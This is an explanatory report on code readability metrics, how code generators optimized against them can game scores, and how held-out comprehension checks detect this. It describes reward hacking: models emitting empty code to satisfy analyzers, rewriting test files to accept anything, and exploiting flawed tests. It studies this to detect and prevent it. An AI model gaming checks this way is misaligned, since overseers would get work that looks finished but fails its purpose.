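# Held-out comprehension checks and rotating metrics for detecting gamed code readability

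## Readability scores, comprehension and how a generator comes to optimize a score

A readability score is a number meant to measure how readable a piece of source code is. Software teams want such scores because reading code takes up so much of their work. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, cite estimates that professional developers spend more than half their time understanding programs. Asking people to assess every new function would take too much time, so teams automate the assessment. The score may come from a formula, a static analyzer (a program that inspects code without running it), a model trained on human ratings, or a large language model acting as judge.

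Language models now write a large share of new code, and some of their developers have started to use readability scores as targets. Here, "generator" means the model or agent that writes the code, together with any training or selection that shapes its output. When a score is the target, a generator may raise it by writing clearer code or by making changes that don't help the reader.

Telling these outcomes apart requires a separate measure of comprehension. Buse and Weimer, in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, define readability as a human judgement of how easy a text is to understand, and that judgement can be wrong. Muñoz Barón and colleagues treat readability and comprehension as distinct because developers sometimes find code readable but still struggle to understand it. In the experiments they collected, readers answered questions about a program, filled in missing parts, looked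 for bugs or extended the code, while researchers recorded whether they succeeded and often how long they took. Comprehension here means what a reader can correctly answer about the code or do with it in a stated time. The time limit matters because a patient enough reader can understand almost any short program.

### What the scores count

The oldest score still in wide use is cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe (1976) defined in *A Complexity Measure* as the number of linearly independent paths through a program. He represented the program as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges. For e edges, n nodes and p separate routines, the complexity is e − n + 2p. In a single routine with orderly control flow, this equals the number of conditions plus one, so three "if" statements with one condition each give 4. A compound test such as "C1 and C2" counts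 as two conditions. McCabe wanted to keep modules small enough to test, and proposed an upper limit of 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". Names, comments and layout don't affect the count.

Cognitive complexity also counts control structures but weights them differently. SonarSource, a company that makes code analyzers, introduced it in 2017. The score rises by one for each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop or a condition, and by a further one for each level of nesting around it. Shorthand that condenses several lines into one adds nothing. Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, compares a function that sums prime numbers through nested loops with one that picks a word from a short list of cases. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but the first has a cognitive complexity of 7 and the second has 1. Campbell also writes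 that the designers expected developers to try to improve their scores, and chose the rules so that doing so would encourage clean code. It is less clear whether the score tracks comprehension. In the pooled data of Muñoz Barón and colleagues, it correlated with reading time and subjective ratings, but the results for correct answers were mixed.

Comment density is simpler. SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics* defines it as comment lines divided by the sum of comment lines and lines of code, so 50% means one comment line for each line of code. Commented-out code counts as comment lines too. The formula doesn't measure whether a comment is useful or true.

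Learned readability models are trained on people's opinions. Buse and Weimer collected 12,000 ratings by asking 120 students to rate 100 short Java snippets from 1 to 5. They then trained classifiers to predict from surface features whether a snippet's average rating would be high or low. Line length and the number of identifiers per line were strong predictors, and blank lines mattered more than comments. The best classifiers sorted 75% to 80% of the snippets correctly, and the model agreed with the average rating better than the typical student did. But the snippets averaged fewer than eight lines, and the researchers deliberately removed the surrounding context. The students never had to answer a question about what the code did, so the model predicts only their impression of its readability.

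Developers can also combine these measures in one score. The Maintainability Index, which Kadam (2026) reviews in *Beyond Passing Tests*, combines program length, cyclomatic complexity and a count of operators and operands. A language model acting as judge needs only the code and an instruction to grade it, without an explicit formula.

### A shipping fee written three ways

Suppose a shop charges 5 for shipping, or nothing if the customer is a member and the order totals at least 50. It adds 8 for any order above 20 kg. Version A of the code puts the whole rule in one function with nested conditions.

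```python
# Version A
def shipping_fee(member, total, weight):
    if member:
        if total >= 50:
            fee = 0
        else:
            fee = 5
    else:
        fee = 5
    if weight > 20:
        fee = fee + 8
    return fee
```

Version B splits the same logic into helper functions and adds a comment that restates each line.

```python
# Version B
# define step_a with total
def step_a(total):
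    # check if total is at least 50
    if total >= 50:
        # return 0
        return 0
    # return 5
    return 5

# define step_b with member and total
def step_b(member, total):
    # check if member is true
    if member:
        # return step_a of total
        return step_a(total)
    # return 5
    return 5

# define step_c with weight
def step_c(weight):
    # check if weight is above 20
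    if weight > 20:
        # return 8
        return 8
    # return 0
    return 0

# define shipping_fee with member, total and weight
def shipping_fee(member, total, weight):
    # return step_b plus step_c
    return step_b(member, total) + step_c(weight)
```

Version C names each quantity after its role in the shop's rule and states the rule once.

```python
# Version C
# Shipping costs 5, or nothing when a member's order totals at least 50.
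# Above 20 kg, every order pays 8 more.
def shipping_fee(is_member, order_total, weight_kg):
    ships_free = is_member and order_total >= 50
    base_fee = 0 if ships_free else 5
    heavy_surcharge = 8 if weight_kg > 20 else 0
    return base_fee + heavy_surcharge
```

Leaving out the line that labels each version, the scores are as follows.

| Score | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
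| Cyclomatic complexity, highest in any function | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, sum over functions | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Cognitive complexity, highest in any function | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Cognitive complexity, sum over functions | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Comment density | 0% | 50% | 29% |

Cyclomatic complexity starts from 1 and Version A has three conditions, so it scores 4. For cognitive complexity, the two outer "if" statements add 1 each and the nested one adds 2. PMD's *Index of code metrics*, the documentation of another static analyzer, does not list "else" among the structures with a nesting increment, so the two "else" branches add 1 each regardless of depth, for a total of 6. In Version C, the "and" and the two conditional expressions add 1 each to both scores.

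Version B still contains three conditions, but each is in its own function. Splitting them up lowers the highest cyclomatic complexity from 4 to 2, but raises the sum from 4 to 7 because every function starts at 1. A score that rewards a low maximum per function and dense comments ranks B first, C second and A last, but a score based on the sum, which is how SonarSource computes its overall figure, ranks B last. Renaming step_a, step_b and step_c changes neither score.

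One question can test a reader's understanding: what does a member pay for shipping an order of 60 that weighs 25 kg? The answer is 8. A reader who assumes that free shipping also waives the weight charge will say 0, and one who overlooks the member rule will say 13, so a wrong answer hints at where the reader went wrong.

Finding out which version readers understand best requires testing them. Version A is short enough to trace line by line. Version B's functions are tiny, but readers have to follow calls through them, and their names carry no information. Version C's comment nearly gives the answer away, which makes it look easiest to understand, but a reader who trusts the comment would go wrong if a later change to the code made it false.

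### How a score reaches the generator

A score can influence a generator's output during training, when someone selects among its finished answers, or while it edits. In reinforcement learning, which is used for training, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a reward function scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) sort the rewards used for code into checks by tools, comparisons with a reference solution, and learned evaluators, and place readability mainly in the last group.

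Tools can also supply a quality reward. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several analyzers into one quality score covering security, reliability, performance, complexity, naming and documentation. Each finding has a weight from 0.5 to 10, depending on its severity, and the quality score is 1/(1 + W), where W is the total weight. Code with no findings scores 1. A single low-severity finding (weight 1) halves the score, and a single medium-severity finding (weight 2.5) cuts it to 0.29. The full reward is 0.2 times a format score, plus 0.3 times the share of tests passed, plus 0.5 times the quality score.

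Suppose the model writes four well-formatted answers. A correct answer with no findings earns 1.00, and a correct one with a low-severity finding earns 0.75. An answer that fails every test but triggers no findings earns 0.70, which is more than the 0.64 for a correct answer with one medium-severity finding. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.77, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. Over many prompts, the model can learn what the formula rewards from these comparisons, without seeing the formula.

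With these weights, quality can rise while correctness falls, as happened with OLMo 2 1B, one of the three small models in the experiment. Compared with training without the quality term, its quality score rose from 0.791 to 0.864 and its correctness fell from 0.305 to 0.217. The other two models improved on both measures. Some reward designs apply the quality term only after the code passes a basic test. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward from Pylint, a Python code checker, that applies only if the code parses, and Masud and colleagues describe a method that adds a preference reward only after the code has run successfully. Such conditions stop broken code from earning the extra reward, but they would not stop Version B, which computes every fee correctly.

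Best-of-n selection does not change the model's weights. The generator writes n answers, a ranker scores them, and the user receives only the top one. If Versions A, B and C were the samples and the ranker gave high scores to simple functions and dense comments, the user would get B. A larger n also makes it more likely that some answer will score well for the wrong reason. The method still takes little compute and performs well. With equal budgets of four, eight or sixteen model calls, Kadam found that best-of-n with an analyzer-based ranker matched or beat planning, self-refinement and prompting for quality in most comparisons on measures outside the ranker. On two open-weight Gemma models, however, the chosen code passed fewer hidden tests as n grew.

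An agent can also come to optimize a score without any training, through feedback it receives while it works. It runs an analyzer, reads the findings, revises the code and repeats until there are no findings left or the budget runs out. In one such loop that Kadam describes, Blyth and colleagues inserted findings from Pylint and from Bandit, a security checker, into the code itself, and gave any revision that failed a test the lowest possible fitness. Over ten rounds, the share of snippets with Bandit findings fell from 45% to 13%. A message that the function in Version A exceeds a complexity limit of 3 could be enough to make an agent write the helpers in Version B.

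### Gaming and the protocols against it

Gaming means raising the readability score without raising comprehension, intentionally or not. Identifying it requires measuring both. Version B beats Version A on some scores, but if readers also answered the shipping question faster and more often correctly with B, that would not be gaming.

The second measurement should be held out, meaning that nobody has used it to reward, select or tune the generator. Kadam recommends at least one held-out measure for each dimension of quality, because several techniques optimize against the same analyzers that benchmarks use for grading. But holding out a measure is not enough. If a team rewards low cyclomatic complexity per function and holds out cognitive complexity, Version B improves on Version A by both measures because splitting the conditions lowers both. The held-out check would then confirm a gain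 that readers might not notice.

Comprehension tasks avoid this overlap by testing readers directly. Evaluators give people a sample of the generator's code and a question or small task with a checkable answer, like the shipping question. This method comes closest to measuring whether people understand the code, but it takes the most reader time.

Paired reviews require less of the reviewer, who sees two versions of code with the same behaviour, without knowing their scores or origin, and chooses between them. Robeyns and Aitchison used a blinded comparison of this kind to look for gaming. Annotators preferred the answer of the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 pairs. However, they were choosing the snippet of "higher quality", and their preference may not match how well they could have answered questions about the code.

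Automated measures can stay useful for longer if the generator has no fixed target. The content of an undisclosed measure is hidden from both the generator and the people who tune it. A rotated measure is replaced or redrawn at random on a schedule, so that no single criterion always earns the reward. Both kinds take far less reader time than comprehension tasks, but evaluators still need evidence that they track comprehension. No known study has run all of these protocols on a generator trained for readability, and much of the evidence about them comes from experiments with software tests and grading rubrics in other fields.

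## Evidence that scores can rise without clearer code

A readability score is a sound target only if it tracks comprehension and continues to do so when a code generator optimizes for it. Researchers have often tested whether scores track comprehension, but mostly on code that people wrote without trying to raise a score. Fewer studies test what happens when a generator optimizes for the score, and most of those examine analyzer findings or correctness rather than what readers understand.

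### Scores and comprehension before optimization

*On Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, by Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, is the broadest test of existing metrics. It compared 121 metrics with how well 63 people understood 50 Java methods, and found none that tracked their understanding. Of the metrics, 105 describe the code itself, including cyclomatic complexity and the features in Buse and Weimer's readability model. Another 11 describe the documentation, and 5 describe the reader's experience or the popularity of the libraries in use. Thirteen of the readers were professional developers and the rest were students, mostly undergraduates.

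The methods came from ten real systems and had roughly 30 to 70 lines of code, far more than Buse and Weimer's snippets. Each reader received up to eight of them and could open related code or search the web. Readers then reported whether they had understood each method. Those who said yes could no longer see the code and had to answer three questions about it, such as what a called method does. This produced 444 evaluations, about nine per method.

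The researchers recorded whether each reader claimed to understand the code, the time taken and the share of correct answers. They also combined time and correctness into a timed score, AU × (1 − t/t_max), where AU is the share of correct answers, t is the reader's time and t_max is the longest time for that method, after capping outliers. Readers claimed to understand the code in about 69% of evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they claimed to understand it but answered at most one of the three questions correctly, so roughly three in ten claims of understanding were wrong by that standard.

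The researchers removed metrics that nearly duplicated others, leaving 73. They correlated each with the outcomes using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and treated absolute values below 0.1 as no correlation. Of the 73 metrics, 51 did not reach that threshold for any outcome. The strongest correlations were only about 0.16 in absolute value. In one of these, readers unexpectedly gave fewer correct answers about methods whose blocks had more coherent vocabulary. Only one metric reached the threshold for reading time.

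Weak metrics might still be useful in combination. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of the data, with 324 evaluations by 46 developers. They combined metrics using LASSO, a regression method that discards weak predictors, and had some success in separating code that readers understood from code they didn't. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, Trockman's team concluded that a useful metric was possible but that confirming it would take more data.

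Scalabrino and colleagues then tried combined models on the larger data set. The best predictions of the share of correct answers had a correlation of 0.37 with the real values, a clear improvement on single metrics. But the typical error was still about 0.3, or one question out of three, and the best classifier mislabelled a third of the evaluations. Some of this improvement may also be unavailable to a generator, which can change only the code, because the models could use the reader's experience and were trained on other evaluations of the same method and by the same reader.

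Cognitive complexity has better support. Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ten data sets, including the data from Scalabrino's team, covering 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. If the score tracks comprehension, people should take longer to understand code with higher complexity, answer fewer questions about it correctly and give it lower ratings.

| Outcome | Data sets | Snippets | Range of correlations | Pooled correlation |
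|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | −0.03 to 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.52 to 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Readers' ratings | 4 | 203 | −0.57 to −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | −0.10 to 0.68 | 0.40 |

The 0.54 correlation with time is far higher than any Scalabrino's team found, but the two teams calculated their correlations differently. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the readers' results for each snippet before correlating them, which removes much of the variation between readers. They also converted Kendall coefficients to Pearson's scale, which usually gives a larger value for the same relationship. Even so, the link with time is the best evidence that any of these scores tracks comprehension. The link with correct answers is weak, perhaps because readers spent longer on difficult snippets until they got them right. A comprehension check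 that ignores time could therefore miss a real difference.

These correlations also cover a narrow range of code. In nine of the ten data sets, the median snippet had a cognitive complexity of 4 or less. More importantly, people wrote this code for reasons other than lowering its score. Code for simple problems tends to score low and be quick to read, but moving a hard problem's conditions into helper functions may lower the score without making the code quicker to read. The relationship may also weaken when machines write the code. In one study that Kadam reviews, readability models trained on human-written code showed only limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-generated Java.

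### What happens when a generator optimizes a score

Some work defines readability by the same features it scores, so the score and readability cannot differ. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) defines readable code as code with high comment density, established naming conventions and low cyclomatic complexity. The method then adjusts the model's internal activations to favor those features. By that definition, even Version B of the shipping function could count as more readable than Version A. Better scores on these features show that the adjustment worked, but they don't show whether readers benefited.

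A model can raise its quality score by writing almost nothing, since an analyzer can't find a fault in an empty file. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that this happened while they were developing REAL, a reinforcement learning method that uses program analysis as a reward. When they rewarded only quality in early experiments, the model learned to produce trivial outputs such as empty code or comments. They give no figures for those runs, but they later compared reward designs on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model.

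The maintainability reward used MyPy, a tool that checks Python code for missing or inconsistent type annotations without running it. A program with no findings earned 1, and any other earned 0. When the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was trained on this reward alone, the share of its programs with no findings rose from 21.8% to 99.8% on 519 test problems. The share that passed all their tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, so about 95% of its programs satisfied the analyzer but failed the task.

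The larger models did not collapse in this way. The 3-billion-parameter model's share of programs without findings rose from 14.1% to 93.8%, while its test pass rate slipped from 49.9% to 46.6%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 15.8% to 94.4% and the pass rate fell from 59.0% to 56.5%. On one of the security benchmarks, the 3-billion model's pass rate fell from 28.1% to 15.9%, but the 7-billion model's rose. The ablation supports the claim that the damage depends on the model and the task, which is narrower than Kadam's general lesson that quality-only rewards collapse to degenerate code.

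Adding test results to the reward prevented the collapse. With both terms, the smallest model passed the tests on 30.6% of the maintainability problems and still had no findings on 95.6%. But Yao and colleagues measured final quality with the same detectors that supplied the reward, and their results don't show whether the extra type annotations helped anyone read the code.

Kadam's re-evaluation, a single-author preprint published in October 2026, gets closer to measuring readability by scoring the same code with several instruments. It compares ways of improving code from four models at equal budgets of up to 16 calls per task. One is an analyzer feedback loop modelled on Blyth and colleagues' loop. It shows the model up to three findings per round from the checkers Pylint, Bandit and Safety, and keeps a revision only if it passes the public tests and has fewer findings. The comparison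 method, best-of-n, uses the same checkers to rank the samples that pass the public tests.

With four calls, the loop left about half as many maintainability issues as best-of-n. SonarQube, the analyzer that counted these issues, also uses reports from the three checkers, so the count was not independent of the feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the code's readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, using a procedure that controlled for length.

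| Generator | Issues per 1,000 lines: single call | Best-of-4 | Analyzer loop | Judge's rating: single call | Best-of-4 | Analyzer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

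The judge rated the loop's code below best-of-n's for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points, and each difference exceeded its 95% margin of error. The loop clearly beat best-of-n in only one of sixteen comparisons on measures other than the analyzers' own counts. These measures were cognitive complexity, the judge's ratings and two security benchmarks based on tests and attacks. The one clear win was on cognitive complexity with gpt-oss-120b, and the loop was clearly worse on the same measure with Claude Opus 5.5.

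The loop raised the judge's rating on three of the four models compared with a single call. But a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the loop's code clearly lower on three models and found no clear difference on the fourth. The comparison is limited because the first judge was a language model that also wrote a quarter of the code, and because the loop stopped early on many tasks and so used fewer calls than its budget allowed.

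Kadam and a colleague rated samples of the code without knowing which technique had produced it. They rated the loop 0.14 points below best-of-n, which is within the margin of error of about 0.26. Across the full sample, Kadam's own ratings tended to be higher when the issue count was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Yet the loop halved the count without earning better ratings than best-of-n. A score can agree well with people's judgement overall even when a particular way of improving it brings no visible benefit. However, the raters only judged the code and did not have to answer questions about it.

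Training on analyzer findings gave a milder result. Kadam trained the two Gemma models with a reward that required passing tests and no findings, then used best-of-4 with them. This produced about a third fewer issues than best-of-4 alone. The judge's rating stayed level on one model and rose by 0.17 on the other. This result and the annotators' preference for the trained model's code in Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment suggest that optimizing against analyzers doesn't have to make code look worse. But in a user study in Kadam's review, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, another analyzer. In a separate study, effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index.

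### How to read a gap between two measures

When a rewarded score rises and another measure doesn't, gaming is one explanation among several. The second measure may be biased. For example, a judge biased toward long explanations will give lower scores to a generator that has learned to be brief, even if readers prefer the shorter code. The second measure may also be too noisy to detect a real improvement. In one benchmark that Kadam cites, language models' readability scores for Python had almost no correlation (0.02) with human ratings. Or the two measures may capture different things, in which case both results can be right. An analyzer may count missing type annotations that barely affect a judge's score.

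Selecting code by a noisy score raises the score more than it raises clarity. Suppose a score is the sum of clarity and random error, both independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If a team picks the highest-scoring of several answers, the score will on average rise twice as much as clarity does, because half of the gain is random error. The chosen code is still clearer on average than a typical answer. Gaming requires that comprehension doesn't improve at all, so a held-out measure that rises more slowly than the rewarded score is not evidence of gaming.

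The evidence is stronger when the rewarded score and reader comprehension rise together at first and then diverge. For example, a team might test readers at the start of training and after every 100 steps. The rewarded score climbs from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, while the share of questions that readers answer correctly goes from 60% to 68%, 69% and then 61%. The early rise suggests that the questions can detect real improvements in this generator's code. A constant bias would affect every check equally, so it could not explain the later fall, and random error is unlikely to produce the same fall again with new readers. The onset, where the score keeps rising but comprehension stalls or drops, lies somewhere after step 100.

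This pattern can also occur without gaming. If nearly all readers already answer correctly, the measure will level off even if the code keeps improving, so a fall is stronger evidence of gaming than a plateau. The effect of a bias can also grow during training, for example when a judge favours long code and the generator's answers get steadily shorter. Repeating the check with different questions or a different kind of task helps rule out such a bias.

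Kadam's results show a similar pattern for security. As best-of-n sampling drew more samples from Gemma 4 31B, the number of maintainability issues kept falling. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 49.5% with one sample to 55.4% with four, then declined with more samples. The initial rise was within the margin of error, so this is weak evidence at best.

The decisive experiment for readability would train a code generator on a reward model that has learned to predict readability judgements, then measure the readability of its code with independent instruments. No well-documented study is known to have done this. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only five use a reward model in training to improve readability or maintainability, and only 70 measure any quality beyond the one they target. Reward models trained on human preferences often favour longer answers,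 so a generator trained on such a reward could score higher simply by writing more. Length also affects comment density, complexity and judges' ratings, and Kadam found no study of code that controls for it.

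## How fast a generator learns a fixed score

The sooner a generator can start gaming its score, the sooner a team needs to test its readers. No known study has measured how soon gaming starts with readability scores. The closest measurements come from general language tasks, where a model optimizes a learned reward, and from coding tasks and puzzles, where a model can pass the tests without solving the problem.

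### Defining and measuring onset

To measure when gaming begins, a team logs the rewarded score and a held-out measure at fixed steps, and decides in advance what change will count as onset. That choice can change the measured onset considerably. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming contest problems, rewarding it for passing an incomplete set of tests and holding out a complete set. The pass rate on the rewarded tests climbed to 0.86, but on the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. If onset is the point where the two pass rates diverge, it came near step 100.

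Beigi and colleagues instead counted hacks, meaning solutions that scored at least 0.8 on the rewarded tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. They placed the onset of hacking at the first checkpoint where hacks made up at least 25% of solutions in two consecutive evaluations, near step 164. The share was about 40% at step 180, so a 50% threshold would have put onset after step 180.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, apply that 50% threshold to a single training step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter rule for answers that a judge grades. The researchers planted a known bias in the reward, so they could also compute a clean reward without it. They counted onset only when the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut were both large enough. They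 tried 12 pairs of thresholds, fixed in advance, and took the onset step that came up most often.

A result in training steps, which count updates to the model, also needs converting to samples and hours before anyone can plan around it. The number of samples measures how many chances the model had to find a trick, and the number of hours determines whether readers can respond in time. By default, Deng and colleagues scored 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step, or 256 samples, but some runs used as few as 128 or as many as 1,024. One hundred steps could therefore mean anything from 12,800 to 102,400 scored samples. Judging by their computing records for the larger set of runs, a step on four A100 processors took about 50 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and just under four minutes for one with 4 billion. The average run of the larger model lasted about 12 hours, so it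 could start and finish between two daily checks.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Work on predicting onset began with Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough preference labels from people would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized language models against the smaller models. The "true" reward in their curves is therefore the larger model's score, and the tasks were general instructions rather than code.

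They measured how far optimization had moved a model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer from the optimized model, take the logarithm of its probability under that model divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the models are identical. With d as its square root, the true reward followed these curves:

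- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward over the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly further optimization erodes it. The researchers fitted both constants separately for each method, and the values vary with the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it.

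Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, best-of-n peaks at d = 1. Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve can also be expressed in terms of the number of samples, n.

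| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.19 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

In this invented case, six samples give nearly all the available gain, and 147 samples reduce it to zero. With the same constants, reinforcement learning reaches its peak gain of 1.36 at d = 2.72, and the gain returns to zero at d = 7.39. The two methods' gains aren't comparable, because in practice each method has its own constants.

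On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain in true reward falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance d at which it peaks, whatever the constants. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. If true reward peaked at step 100 and the formula held far enough, the whole gain would be gone by about step 270.

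Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further in KL for the same improvement. When they plotted true reward against the rewarded score instead, the methods looked much more alike.

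Random error of the kind described earlier slows the gain in quality but doesn't reverse it. If quality peaks and then falls, the score must have another kind of error, such as one that grows as the model moves into unfamiliar answers.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curves on methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. That rate therefore rose and then fell with these methods too, but the evidence for the logarithm is weak because a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, which is a bad sign for readability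 scores that reward comments.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. This agrees with the early square-root rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, but the achievable gain stops growing once K passes roughly log M, and further optimization only adds risk. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people.

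Increasing the training data from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum achievable gain by only about 41%. This suggests stopping early with a readability model trained on a few thousand judgements. The law doesn't apply to a formula such as comment density, which has no training data, and it doesn't predict how fast quality falls after the gain reaches its maximum.

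Not every imperfect score produces a peak. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Wahi also cites an analysis of best-of-n in which true reward could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A team therefore can't assume it will have an early period of real improvement in which to prepare its checks.

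### Recent onsets in tests and puzzles

More recently, researchers have observed particular exploits in code. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models solve a puzzle by combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The model returned both its solution and the file that tested it, so it could earn the reward by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers could check the arithmetic exactly, so they had a reliable held-out measure.

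| Study | Models | Task | Threshold | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Eight models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Number puzzle with editable tests | None fixed; hacking rate over time | Within about 100 steps in susceptible models after fine-tuning |
| Beigi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | Contest problems with flawed tests | 25% hacks in two consecutive evaluations | Near step 164 |
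| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters | LeetCode problems with a loophole in the tests | 50% hacks at one step | Varies by recipe and by run |

Only two of the eight models in Countdown-Code learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but the susceptible ones were exploiting the tests within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%, so the 100-step figure does not apply to language models in general.

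In the PRIME experiment, warning signs appeared well before step 164. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked the model about a fixed set of solutions and had two other language models grade its answers. The grades crossed the researchers' threshold near step 27 for assessing whether a solution was correct, near step 47 for predicting whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and near step 103 for explaining how a wrong solution could pass. The grades also helped forecast hacking. Among checkpoints with fewer than 5% hacks, those with the highest grades averaged 37% hacks 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with the lowest.

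A low rate of visible hacking is therefore not very reassuring. But the last warning sign appeared at about the time the pass rate on the complete tests peaked. A team that logged that held-out pass rate would have noticed a problem soon afterwards, without questioning the model.

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs under 33 training recipes, which differed in the starting model, the order of problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem. The same starting model reached the 50% threshold at very different steps under different recipes, so one run can be a poor guide to the next. They cite Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) for the finding that the initial frequency of hacking helps predict when hacking begins. In Deng and colleagues' own runs, initial frequency did not determine onset, and a model that hacked more often before training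 could take much longer to reach the threshold.

Onset also varies by chance between runs of the same recipe. Across eight recipes, the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five other runs by 24% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. The simulator's predictions, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, were off by 11%. But the simulator only covers new recipes for the same pool of problems, so a team would need its own reference runs before using it elsewhere.

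### What speeds or slows learning

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a trick that the model produces. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the trick, a step with 256 samples has a 23% chance of including at least one case, and a step with 1,024 samples has a 64% chance. If the chance per answer is 1 in a million, the trick would take about 3,900 steps of 256 samples to appear on average, far more than these runs lasted.

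This helps explain why Deng and colleagues found that more answers per problem can make onset earlier. But the effect depends on whether onset is measured in steps or in scored samples. If four times as many answers per problem halve the number of steps to onset, the generator still needs twice as many scored samples to reach it.

Estimating such small probabilities in advance is difficult. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a method that steers a model towards possible exploits and then corrects for the steering. Early in training, the method underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude.

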